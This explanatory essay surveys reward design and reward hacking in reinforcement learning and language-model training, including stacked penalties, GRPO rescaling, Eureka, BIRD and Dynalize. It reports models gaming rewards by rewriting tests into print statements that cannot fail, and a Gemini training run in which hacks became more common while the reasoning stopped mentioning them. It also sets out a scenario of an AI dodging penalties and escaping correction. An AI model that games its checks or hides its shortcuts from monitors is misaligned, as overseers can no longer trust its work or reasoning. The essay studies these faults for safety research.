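Language models can read far more rollouts than people can, as OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins showed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model regularly read a sample of rollouts throughout training, look for bad behaviour that the reward model seemed to favour, and write penalties for it. A second model applied these penalties to every rollout.

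They tested this on clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained with the reward model alone, its score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Bad habits came to appear in most answers and even in the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. With the penalties, they could train longer, and benchmark results improved.

This is good evidence that a language model can find faults that a reward model misses, though this requires running two more models during training. The language model can still miss faults that resemble good work, and the penalties become part of the reward, so they may have loopholes too. A single audit would probably not be enough. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had already found, continuing to look for new ones still improved the results.

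## When do stacked rewards and penalties work against each other?

Most of the repairs described so far added a term to the reward, such as a penalty for contact or a bonus for a good critique. Designers usually judge a new term by whether it fixes the fault they added it for. But training increases the sum of all the terms, so a term that works well alone can fail or cause a new fault when combined with others.

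### Penalties that add up until inaction pays

Suppose again that a racing agent earns 10 points for a pass and loses 30 for a collision, and that it collides in one of every five attempts. Trying to pass is worth 4 points on average. The designer then adds a second 30-point penalty for hitting a car from behind, which applies to the same collisions. The average falls to 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2 points, so the agent does better by staying where it is. Either penalty alone would have left passing worthwhile. Gran Turismo's three collision penalties could also all apply to a single bump, but the team chose a small value for the one that covered every contact.

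Penalties applied at every step can add up until an agent scores better by failing early. For example, an agent that cannot yet reach its goal might lose 10 points if it falls over, which ends the episode. One penalty of 0.02 per step takes away 4 points over 200 steps, two take away 8, and three take away 12. With three, the agent loses fewer points by falling over immediately than by trying for all 200 steps.

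In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues measured how quickly penalties set by hand become hard to balance. Working at Ubisoft, they trained a simulated game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

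| Penalties | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at reaching the goal |
| Looking away, lava | 49 | Two met both requirements and did well |
| Looking away, lava, low energy | 343 | None met all three and did well |

Weights from 0.1 to 2 worked well when there was one penalty, but with two penalties the only good pairs were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. If the paper lists these weights in the same order as its formula, a designer who had settled on 1.0 for the looking-away penalty would have had to cut it to 0.25 or 0.10 after adding the lava penalty.

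The searches probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Roy and colleagues ran each combination once, for 3 million steps, so some sound rewards may have failed because of bad luck or too little training. A finer grid might also have included a combination that worked.

### New terms that weaken old ones

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o's flattery was that new training signals had weakened one that was restraining it. This can happen even if nobody changes the old signal. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the other signals together favour flattery by 0.2. The frank answer wins by 0.1. If developers add a thumbs-up signal that favours flattery by another 0.2, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. (These numbers are invented.)

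A new term can also weaken an old one when the two concern different behaviours. Many training methods rescale the total reward to keep its spread constant. If the restraining signal has a standard deviation of 1 and developers add an unrelated signal with a standard deviation of 3, the total's standard deviation is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. After rescaling, the restraining signal has less than a third of its former effect. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of adding rewards before rescaling them, since the term with the largest scale dominates.

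A gain in one term can also offset a loss in another. Verma describes a search agent whose reward rose while its accuracy fell. The reward scored the answer from 0 to 1, added a bonus for using the retrieved text, and subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. For example, an agent that averages 0.27 for its answers and a net 0.20 from the bonus and penalties scores 0.47. If its answer score falls to 0.20 and the net from the other terms rises to 0.30, its total rises to 0.50.

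### Behaviour that moves out of sight

A system can avoid a penalty by giving up the behaviour or by hiding it from the grader, and training favours whichever is easier to learn. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

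During training, the model's use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone monitoring only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. That fall of about 10% is much smaller than 61%, so the model may also have discussed the remaining ones more briefly or in milder terms.

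In a comparable run where the grader could not read the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it increased hacking, because the quoted passage does not cover whether hacks also became more common in the comparison run.

OpenAI found that some of its graders had also read the reasoning of models in training. It found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well people could monitor the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusions, but warned that the evidence could not rule out a weak effect that mattered over a very large training run, such as a model learning to leave out rare mentions of harmful goals. The reviewer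 put the probability of this at perhaps 3%.

### Small differences that rescaling enlarges

GRPO normally divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. This puts easy and hard questions on a common scale, but it can make a trivial difference in reward count as much as a wrong answer. The table compares two groups of four answers. In the second, all four are correct, but one loses 0.01 for being slightly long.

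| Rewards in the group | Difference from the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.99 | 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0025, −0.0075 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

Training discourages the slightly long answer as strongly as the wrong one. Reducing the length penalty to 0.001 would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the change. The problem grows as a model improves, because more groups contain only correct answers, whose rewards differ only in minor terms. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives this as the reason Cursor does not use this division.

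The division also changes how much each question counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a small improvement on a question the model solves with probability p receives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1% or 99%.

Terms that nearly cancel cause similar trouble. If a correct answer earns 1 but loses 0.98 for length, it scores 0.02, while a short wrong answer scores 0. Dividing by the standard deviation makes that 0.02 gap count as much as a large one, and a small error in either term could reverse which answer scores higher.

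Leaving out the division can also cause problems. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. About 76% of its outputs had the correct format with ordinary GRPO, but none did in any of the five runs without the division. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the format reward was small compared with the correctness reward. In groups whose answers were equally correct, the division enlarged the format reward, just as it exaggerates an unimportant length penalty, and this may have made the format reward strong enough to learn from.

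Liu and colleagues propose rescaling each reward separately before adding them. In a group of two answers, ordinary GRPO gives the same signal whether the better answer earns one of two available rewards or both. Their method gives a signal twice as large for earning both as for earning one. In the tool-calling task, the method raised correct formatting to about 81% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

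Rescaling each reward separately would not fix the 0.01 length penalty, though, because it would enlarge the penalty in every group where lengths differed, including groups where some answers were wrong. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by using a length reward that was either 0 or 1. A designer using a graded penalty would need to give the length term a small weight after rescaling it.

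### Making one reward depend on another

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a lower weight keeps an easy reward from crowding out a harder one. They trained models on competition mathematics, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. A smaller model earned nearly all of the reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy dropped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a competition test, by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

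They had more success giving the length point only to correct answers. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length point for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate rescaling, length point for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
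| Separate rescaling, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When any short answer could earn the length point, training made the model less accurate. Restricting which short answers could earn it recovered the lost accuracy only when combined with separate rescaling. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain from 53.1% to 57.7% is between one and two problems. On the other four tests, adding the restriction under separate rescaling changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 percentage points.

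Verma repaired the search agent with a smoother version of the same condition. If F is the answer's score from 0 to 1 and H is the sum of the bonuses and penalties for habits, the new reward is

F + F × σ(F) × H, where σ(F) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ).

A completely wrong answer earns nothing for good habits. At F = 0.5, habits count at about 31% of their full value, and at F = 1 they count at about 73%. Verma reports that this stopped the hacking. σ(F) only varies between 0.5 and 0.73, so most of the effect comes from multiplying by F, and a simpler formula might have worked as well.

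The condition removes penalties as well as bonuses from wrong answers, so an agent that is going to fail can make a dozen pointless searches without lowering its reward. If the penalties on a fully correct answer total more than about 1.37, its reward falls below zero, which is less than a wrong answer would get. A designer who adds penalties one at a time could exceed that total without noticing.

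### Length and language terms in reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models often want shorter answers, because long ones are slow and expensive. Composer 2's length penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x is a weighted sum of the tokens used for thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and the final message, plus the number of tool calls and turns. The constants k and q control how the curve bends. The cost of one more unit of effort is (1 + kx)^(−q), which starts at 1 and falls as x grows.

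Cursor doesn't publish the values of k and q, but k = 1 and q = 0.5 make a simple example. The first 3 units of effort then add 2 points to the penalty, as does going from 99 units to 120. The penalty therefore discourages wasted effort on an easy request without deterring long work on a hard one. Cursor reports that the model learned efficient habits such as making several tool calls at once.

Moonshot AI, which made the Kimi K2.5 model that Cursor built Composer 2 on, used a different length penalty for its earlier Kimi k1.5 (2025). It compared the lengths of the answers to each question and scored the correct ones from 0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. Wrong answers could lose points for being long but not gain any for being short. Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning early on, so it trained without one first and added it later. Like dividing by the standard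 deviation, this method can turn a small difference in length into a large difference in score. If the shortest and longest answers are both correct and contain 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, they still receive 0.5 and −0.5 before any weighting.

*Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write programs for graphics processors, tried Kimi's length penalty on a 14-billion-parameter model. After ten training steps, the model no longer wrote out its reasoning, and its reward collapsed. This may have happened because the tasks were hard. When every answer in a group is wrong, the penalty still scores longer answers below shorter ones, so the model learns only to shorten its answers.

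A strict limit can cause the opposite problem. *DLER* (2025) describes a penalty that gave zero reward to any answer over the target length. For many questions, all 16 attempts ran over, so the model learned nothing from them. Training then concentrated on shorter, easier questions that the model could already solve.

The timing and strength of the penalty matter. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applied the same length penalty to two versions of a model. The version with 50,000 steps of initial training became accurate and brief. Training failed for the version with only 5,000 steps because that version had not yet learned to reach correct answers in fewer words. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a penalty strength of 1.0 made answers much shorter but limited performance gains, while a strength of 0.33 kept most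 of the gains and still shortened answers substantially.

The Gran Turismo team similarly found that a contact penalty worked better once the agent could drive well near other cars. A method called GRPO-λ automates this timing by applying the length penalty only to the questions with the highest share of correct answers, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

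DeepSeek's R1 (2025) tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so its developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language to the accuracy reward. They reported that this slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read. Unlike Google's accidental penalty, this term was deliberately applied to the reasoning. It doesn't obviously reward hiding a shortcut, because an honest description in the right language earns just as much. But the small loss of accuracy shows that even a mild term can work against the main goal.

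### When an extra term helps

An extra term is more likely to help when it rewards something that success already requires. Liu and colleagues first trained a model to write programs using two rewards, one for passing tests and one for brevity when all tests passed. They then added a third reward for code that ran without errors. A program that crashes is unlikely to pass its tests, so the new reward mostly supported the one for passing tests. The table shows the results with separate rescaling.

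| Benchmark | Tests passed, two rewards | Tests passed, three rewards | Programs with errors, two rewards | Programs with errors, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.3% | 67.8% | 23.5% | 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 65.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 71.2% | 69.4% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Taco | 48.4% | 45.1% | 36.2% | 28.0% |

Errors fell on all four benchmarks, but the pass rate barely changed on two and fell by about 2 and 3 points on the other two. One reason may be that the third reward also went to programs that ran but gave wrong results.

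A term can also help by blocking an easy way to increase another reward. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compared training with and without a length penalty. Without it, the model's final answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length, which the researchers interpreted as hacking a reward that favoured long answers. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers stayed shorter. Gran Turismo's small penalty for any contact similarly discouraged collisions that the rules about blame did not catch.

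### Setting limits instead of weights

Roy and colleagues proposed replacing hand-set penalties with limits. The designer states how often each unwanted behaviour may occur, for example that the character may be in lava on at most 1% of steps, and an algorithm finds the penalty needed to achieve that. Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return J among those that satisfy

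Cₖ ≤ dₖ for every behaviour k,

where Cₖ is how often the behaviour occurs and dₖ is the limit. The usual method combines the return and the limits in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L = J − λ₁(C₁ − d₁) − λ₂(C₂ − d₂) − …

Each λ, called a multiplier, is the weight of a penalty. Training changes the policy to increase L and, at intervals, adjusts each multiplier in proportion to Cₖ − dₖ, keeping it at or above zero. If the character spends 6% of its time in lava against a limit of 1%, the weight of the lava penalty rises. If the time drops to 0.5%, the weight starts to fall, but more slowly than it rose because the gap is smaller.

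Setting limits instead of fixed penalty weights addresses the problem of penalties that add up. If two limits cover the same collisions, both penalties fall once the agent is below both limits, so counting a fault twice doesn't leave its total penalty permanently too high. Limits are also easier to choose than weights, because a designer can say what spending 1% of the time in lava means but not what a lava weight of 0.25 means.

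The method worked well when the character had one limit to meet, but with five at once it met the limits and never learned to reach the goal. This was partly because the researchers had made the weights on the goal and the limits add up to 1 to keep the multipliers from growing without bound. In a test that required the character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, the multiplier had kept growing until training broke down. The change kept training stable, but it let the limits dilute the main reward, much as a new training signal can. If the goal and five limits have equal weights, the goal counts for only a sixth of the total.

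They solved this by adding success as another limit, which required the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The character then met all the limits and reached the goal. It learned faster when the weight on this success requirement could also be applied to the main reward, which included small rewards for progress. The method also worked in a larger game world with four behavioural limits, though training took up to 50 million steps.

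The comparison with hand-set weights is not entirely even, because the five-limit agents trained for 10 million steps and each agent in the weight search trained for 3 million. But the search over three penalties used about a billion steps in total and found nothing that worked well, so using limits probably took much less training for this task.

Limits on violations would suit some safety requirements better than ordinary reward weights. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of agents that simulate caregiving, points out that if safety is one of five rescaled rewards, an attempt that scores 8 on its goal but violates safety could rank above a safe one that scores 5. Under a strict limit, the penalty would keep rising while violations exceeded the limit. But a limit on average violations still permits some, and the agent may exceed it often during training.

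The designer still has to measure the right behaviour. A limit on how often a model mentions shortcuts would have had the same flaw as Google's accidental penalty, since the model could meet it by taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

A later paper, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), uses only part of the method. It keeps the multiplier fixed, which makes the multiplier an ordinary hand-set penalty, and leaves automatic adjustment to future work. It also puts a hard cap on the unwanted signal and uses that cap to derive a guaranteed bound on how well the agent does at the real task. The guarantee depends on a relationship specific to that gridworld, where the researchers built in the gap between the reward and the real goal. Designers of larger systems rarely know that gap in advance.

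## Which repairs recur, and can they be automated?

Practitioners in robotics, games and language models use much the same repairs. The table sorts them into six kinds and gives one case of each.

| Repair | Case | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a signal | OpenAI removed the reward that had favoured goblins | No result yet, because the next model had already started training |
| Add a penalty | Sony AI penalised GT Sophy for any contact | Partly: agents trained without it were more aggressive, but it also made them timid |
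| Pay for change instead of a state | A simulated humanoid earned reward for improving its posture, not for holding it | Yes, across ten training runs |
| Count cases that had been dropped | Jackson and colleagues kept Composer's invalid tool calls as negative examples | They say it fixed the problem, but give no figures |
| Alter the environment or data | Sony AI trained GT Sophy against a mixture of opponents | Yes, in a comparison of three groups of opponents |
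| Suppress the symptom by prompt | OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid creatures | No figures, and the habit stayed in the model |

The three repairs from games and robotics were tested by comparing agents trained with and without them. For the three from language models, the only evidence is the developer's own statement, perhaps because retraining a commercial model just to test a patch is expensive. GT Sophy's contact penalty has also been in use for a long time and was still part of the reward in 2025.

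Adding a prompt instruction is the weakest repair because it leaves the trained habit in place. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's instruction, which bans mentions of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back, which is useful only because the model still has the habit.

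### Faults that fade and return

A patch can look successful because the fault has faded for some other reason. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) saw a fault fade by itself while they trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although nothing in the prompt suggested doing so.

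In many attempts during roughly the first ten training steps, the models rewrote the tests. Most of these attempts failed because the models' own solutions could not pass the new tests. For about the next 15 steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with print statements that could not fail, and this behavior soon dominated training. The pattern held across five training runs of each model.

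Nobody had repaired anything in between. A developer who added a penalty at step 10 and checked the results at step 20 would probably have concluded that the penalty worked.

Wu and Tang trace the return of hacking to a shortage of reward from correct solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer problems and did go back. They also limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. Hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower.

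They then tested several repairs. One steered the model away from shortcuts while it wrote its answers. Another penalised attempts that Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged as seeming to exploit the tests. For a third, the researchers compared the model's internal activations on 60 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair about gaming a measure and the other about honest work, to find a direction associated with shortcuts. They then cut the reward of attempts that scored above average in that direction. The table shows the better of two versions of this third method.

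| Repair | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Steering while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward cut by shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

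The researchers measured hacking with the tests open to the model, and measured solutions with the tests locked so that cheating could not raise a model's "solved" figure.

The best patch multiplies the reward by 1 − ασ(z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's shortcut score exceeds the average, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and α sets the strength. Wu and Tang call this a discount, but at their chosen strength of α = 2 it punishes attempts with above-average shortcut scores by turning positive rewards negative. For an attempt one standard deviation above average, a reward of 3.5 becomes about −1.6, compared with about 0.9 at α = 1. These negative rewards may be why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hacking from 84.0% to 24.9%.

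No patch did as well as locking the tests during training. Wu and Tang accept that locking them is usually the simpler repair, and say they left the tests open to study hacking. These results suggest trying to close a loophole before penalising its use, though developers often cannot close one so cleanly. Training lasted only 200 steps, so the results do not show whether hacking would have returned later despite the patches.

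### Eureka

Someone still had to notice each of these faults, think of a change and retrain the system. Researchers have tried to automate the search for such changes since at least 2009, at first by testing different numbers or recombining formulas. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model instead, and most later systems follow its design.

Eureka gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the source code of a simulated environment, without its reward function. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards as Python programs. Eureka trains a policy on each one and scores the policies on the task metric. It then shows GPT-4 the best candidate, along with the value of every reward term at intervals during training, and asks for 16 revisions. Each search has five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so each task used up to 400 candidate rewards.

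The statistics on each term are meant to show GPT-4 why a reward failed, which a single score cannot do. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the task metric, the average score on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on 24 of 29 robot tasks (83%). The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka had the advantage of choosing its rewards using the same metric that decided the winner. Eureka trains every candidate with one algorithm, so its rewards may be overfitted to that algorithm, as those of Booth and colleagues' participants were.

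This kind of search can keep a reward that doesn't make sense. In the paper's example of Eureka's edits, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target position, and one edit adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast. Before weighting, the penalty is zero below a speed of 0.5 and e^(−5(speed − 0.5)) above it. The penalty therefore shrinks as the object spins faster, from close to 1 just over the limit to about 0.007 at a speed of 1.5. A person reading the formula would probably call this a mistake, but Eureka evaluates a reward only by the policy it produces.

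Eureka improved on the human-written rewards it started from, even poor ones. Ma, Liang and colleagues suspect that designers usually know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward.

The Eureka researchers also tried replacing the task metric with a person's written comments while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. They showed 20 people videos of the resulting gait and the gait Eureka had produced from the metric. A large majority preferred the gait shaped by comments, which was slower but looked steadier.

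### Gran Turismo without a task metric

Eureka's method could not be applied directly to racing because nobody has a reliable formula for sportsmanship. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues built a system for Gran Turismo 7 that starts from a one-sentence request for an agent that wins races, follows the rules and is a good sport.

In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten reward functions. A filter uses the trajectory alignment coefficient to keep the five that best fit the preferences collected so far. The system trains an agent on each, and a second model compares every pair of agents using video and game data. A person then watches the overall winner and writes comments for the next round.

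The researchers ran each version of the system ten times. A finished agent was valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
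| Ten rewards per round, comments from a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A few comments from one of the researchers improved validity far more than the wider search did. Without these comments, agents tended to exceed the limits on contact and leaving the course.

The filter probably contributed little. It was comfortably better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons, and the system had collected just 30 when it last used the filter.

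The language model chose terms well. All 200 rewards it wrote included progress, collisions and track limits, as GT Sophy's own reward does. Changing only the weights could make nearly all of them agree closely with the best one, so choosing weights seems to have been harder than choosing terms. Eureka's researchers suspected the same of human designers. But matching the best reward on recorded races did not guarantee the same driving. Of two poor rewards retuned this way and used to retrain agents, one produced agents that finished higher but collided more.

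### Which parts of the loop help

By 2026 there were many such systems, each tested on different tasks. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced the BIRD benchmark, which runs them under the same conditions. The paper compared six methods, including Eureka, on simulated robot tasks, and nearly all of the methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which maintains several populations of rewards instead of revising a single winner, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The other methods were hard to tell apart.

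Of the 30 design choices that the researchers tried adding to existing methods, these four clearly helped:

- testing the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback given to the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

Feedback on individual reward terms was not among the four, although Eureka's scores had dropped without it. The two studies used different tasks, and the newer one used a much stronger language model, which may need less help.

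Even revision mattered less than Eureka's results had suggested. With a budget of 16 candidate reward functions, Eureka did about equally well on seven of ten tasks whether it wrote all 16 at once or spread them over several rounds of revision. Revision helped on the other three. The researchers think later rounds add little because they mostly adjust weights.

They also combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second overall. However, a high score did not always mean good behaviour. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but all nine looked unnatural to two raters, both authors of the paper, who watched recordings without knowing which method had produced them.

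The only two raters were authors with a stake in the results, but the humanoid cases were clear. On those tasks, 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The problem was less common on the other tasks. Across all the tasks, the raters judged that 75 recordings largely completed the task, and found 11 of those unnatural.

### Dynalize

Eureka and its successors change the reward between training runs. Dynalize, an October 2026 system by Baldo and colleagues in which a language model writes penalties, changes it during a single run.

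1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 prompts. It sees their scores and whether each one beat the average for its prompt, because training reinforces those that did.
2. The model looks for bad habits among the higher-scoring rollouts and describes them as penalties. The system adds at most one at a time. The habit must appear under at least two prompts, and a second check rejects penalties that duplicate existing ones.
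3. A smaller, faster model judges every new rollout against the whole list.
4. The system retires a penalty once none of the sampled rollouts triggers it.

The reward for a rollout is

s − λ(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …),

where s is the reward model's score, each h is 1 if the judge finds that habit and 0 if not, and λ is 0.5. Suppose one answer scores 1.4 but triggers three penalties, and another scores 0.6 and triggers none. The first ends up with −0.1, so training now favours the second.

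Baldo and colleagues tested their counselling model on MindEval, which rates simulated sessions from 1 to 6, and their story-writing model on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

| Training | MindEval | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, best point | 3.69 | 58.9 |
| Reward model alone, late in training | 3.39 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize, best point | 3.92 | 62.1 |
| Dynalize, late in training | 3.84 | 60.8 |

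Late in training, Dynalize was ahead of the ordinary run by 0.45 points on MindEval, the counselling benchmark, and by 4.8 points on creative writing. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have recovered about two-thirds of the MindEval gain and 60% of the creative writing gain, so most of the benefit came from preventing the late decline. The MindEval figures compare only one run of each kind. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, but two other judges found similar or larger gaps on MindEval.

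More than half of the 20 counselling penalties describe padding or excessive length. A plain length penalty might therefore have produced part of the gain, but the researchers do not report testing one.

### What the penalties left behind

Some habits disappeared within a few steps, and Dynalize retired their penalties. The most common ones never went away completely. The counselling model still sometimes asked several questions at once, opened with filler such as "Nice", or told patients what they had realised before they said so. Those penalties stayed, so the list tended to grow. One reply that the paper presents as an improvement still opens with "Got it" and asks two questions.

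Replies from the model trained on the reward model alone triggered more than four penalties on average, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

Dynalize can react to a habit only after it has spread. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew as it did in ordinary training until a penalty covered it. In ordinary training, the share reached about 60%. Dynalize can also retire a penalty too early. In the creative-writing run, the system added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45.

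A growing list of penalties can also punish one behaviour several times, despite the check for duplicates. Three of the counselling penalties cover unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques, and two more followed. If the first three were active together, a reply explaining why a breathing exercise works could lose 1.5 points, more than the average reply's score of about 1. The model might then stop explaining exercises even when an explanation would help.

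The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons that marked the discovered habits as worse to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model was as accurate as the old one on test data (78.6% against 78.5%), but training on it produced the same rise and fall in MindEval scores. Most of the habits Dynalize then found were new. The repair may well have worked on the old habits, but it did not make the reward model safe to optimise.

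### What automation leaves to people

Automated repair still needs some way to decide what counts as a fault. Eureka relies on a task metric, and Sony's system relies partly on a person's comments. In Dynalize, a language model decides that a counsellor should not say "Sounds good" before a question, which may be a matter of taste. It also decides that a counsellor should not start planning for tomorrow when a patient is talking about today, which is a clinical judgement.

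Experts may not agree on such judgements either. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' replies, even with a shared rubric. BIRD's two raters also agreed less about whether a robot moved naturally (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether it had completed its task (0.83).

People also have to check that the judge can see the fault. In the BIRD study, a language model scored recordings in which the camera angle hid the result. The researchers discovered this only by watching the recordings themselves, and then made new ones. Some things never show up on video, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm. The raters' judgements of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on simple manipulation tasks, but only at 0.36 on tasks that involved caring for a person.

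Giving the judge measurements as well as video can help. In the Gran Turismo study, the judge model agreed with people in 63% of comparisons when it had only video and in 74% when it also had the game's data. People agreed with one another in 79%. But a designer first has to know which measurements matter.

A judge that works early in a search may also fail later, when the policies are better. In the BIRD study, the language model's ratings of weak policies differed from the benchmark's scores by around 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as people's ratings did. For the best policies, the model's error rose to about 0.42, while people's stayed about the same.

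## What does this practice imply for specifying the goals of stronger systems?

Some researchers expect faults in reward functions to become harder to catch as AI systems grow more capable, until fixing them one at a time stops working. Their argument has four premises.

1. Designers patch a reward after they see a failure.
2. Each patch closes the failure they saw, and perhaps a few similar ones.
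3. A stronger optimiser finds more of the failures that remain.
4. Sooner or later, one of those failures will be hidden from the designers, or will do too much damage for them to learn from it.

If all four hold, patching alone cannot produce a safe goal for a very capable system.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. When its programmers give it more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for that. The AI then tries, in turn, giving people cocaine, inventing a drug that is not on the banned list, paying people to administer heroin, and advertising heroin. The programmers widen the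 penalty each time, until the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

The next strategy tends to resemble the last because a penalty doesn't change the original goal. Suppose heroin scores 100 on the happiness measure, cocaine 98 and jokes 10. A 100-point penalty on heroin cuts its score to 0, so cocaine becomes the best option.

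Yudkowsky expects this pattern only when the system searches for whatever scores best, the setting has too many possibilities to list, and the designers lack an exact definition of success. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a designer can check every square. Chess doesn't meet the third, because its rules define a win exactly. Some of the practical cases also differ on the third condition. A checker for Connections can verify a correct answer completely, so counting the words in each group closes that loophole permanently, but nobody has an equally exact definition of sportsmanship.

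Yudkowsky concedes that the story could end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and let the programmers edit it, but he would not want to rely on that. The page recommends restricting a system to kinds of action that people have approved, instead of allowing everything except the kinds on a banned list.

### How well the premises hold

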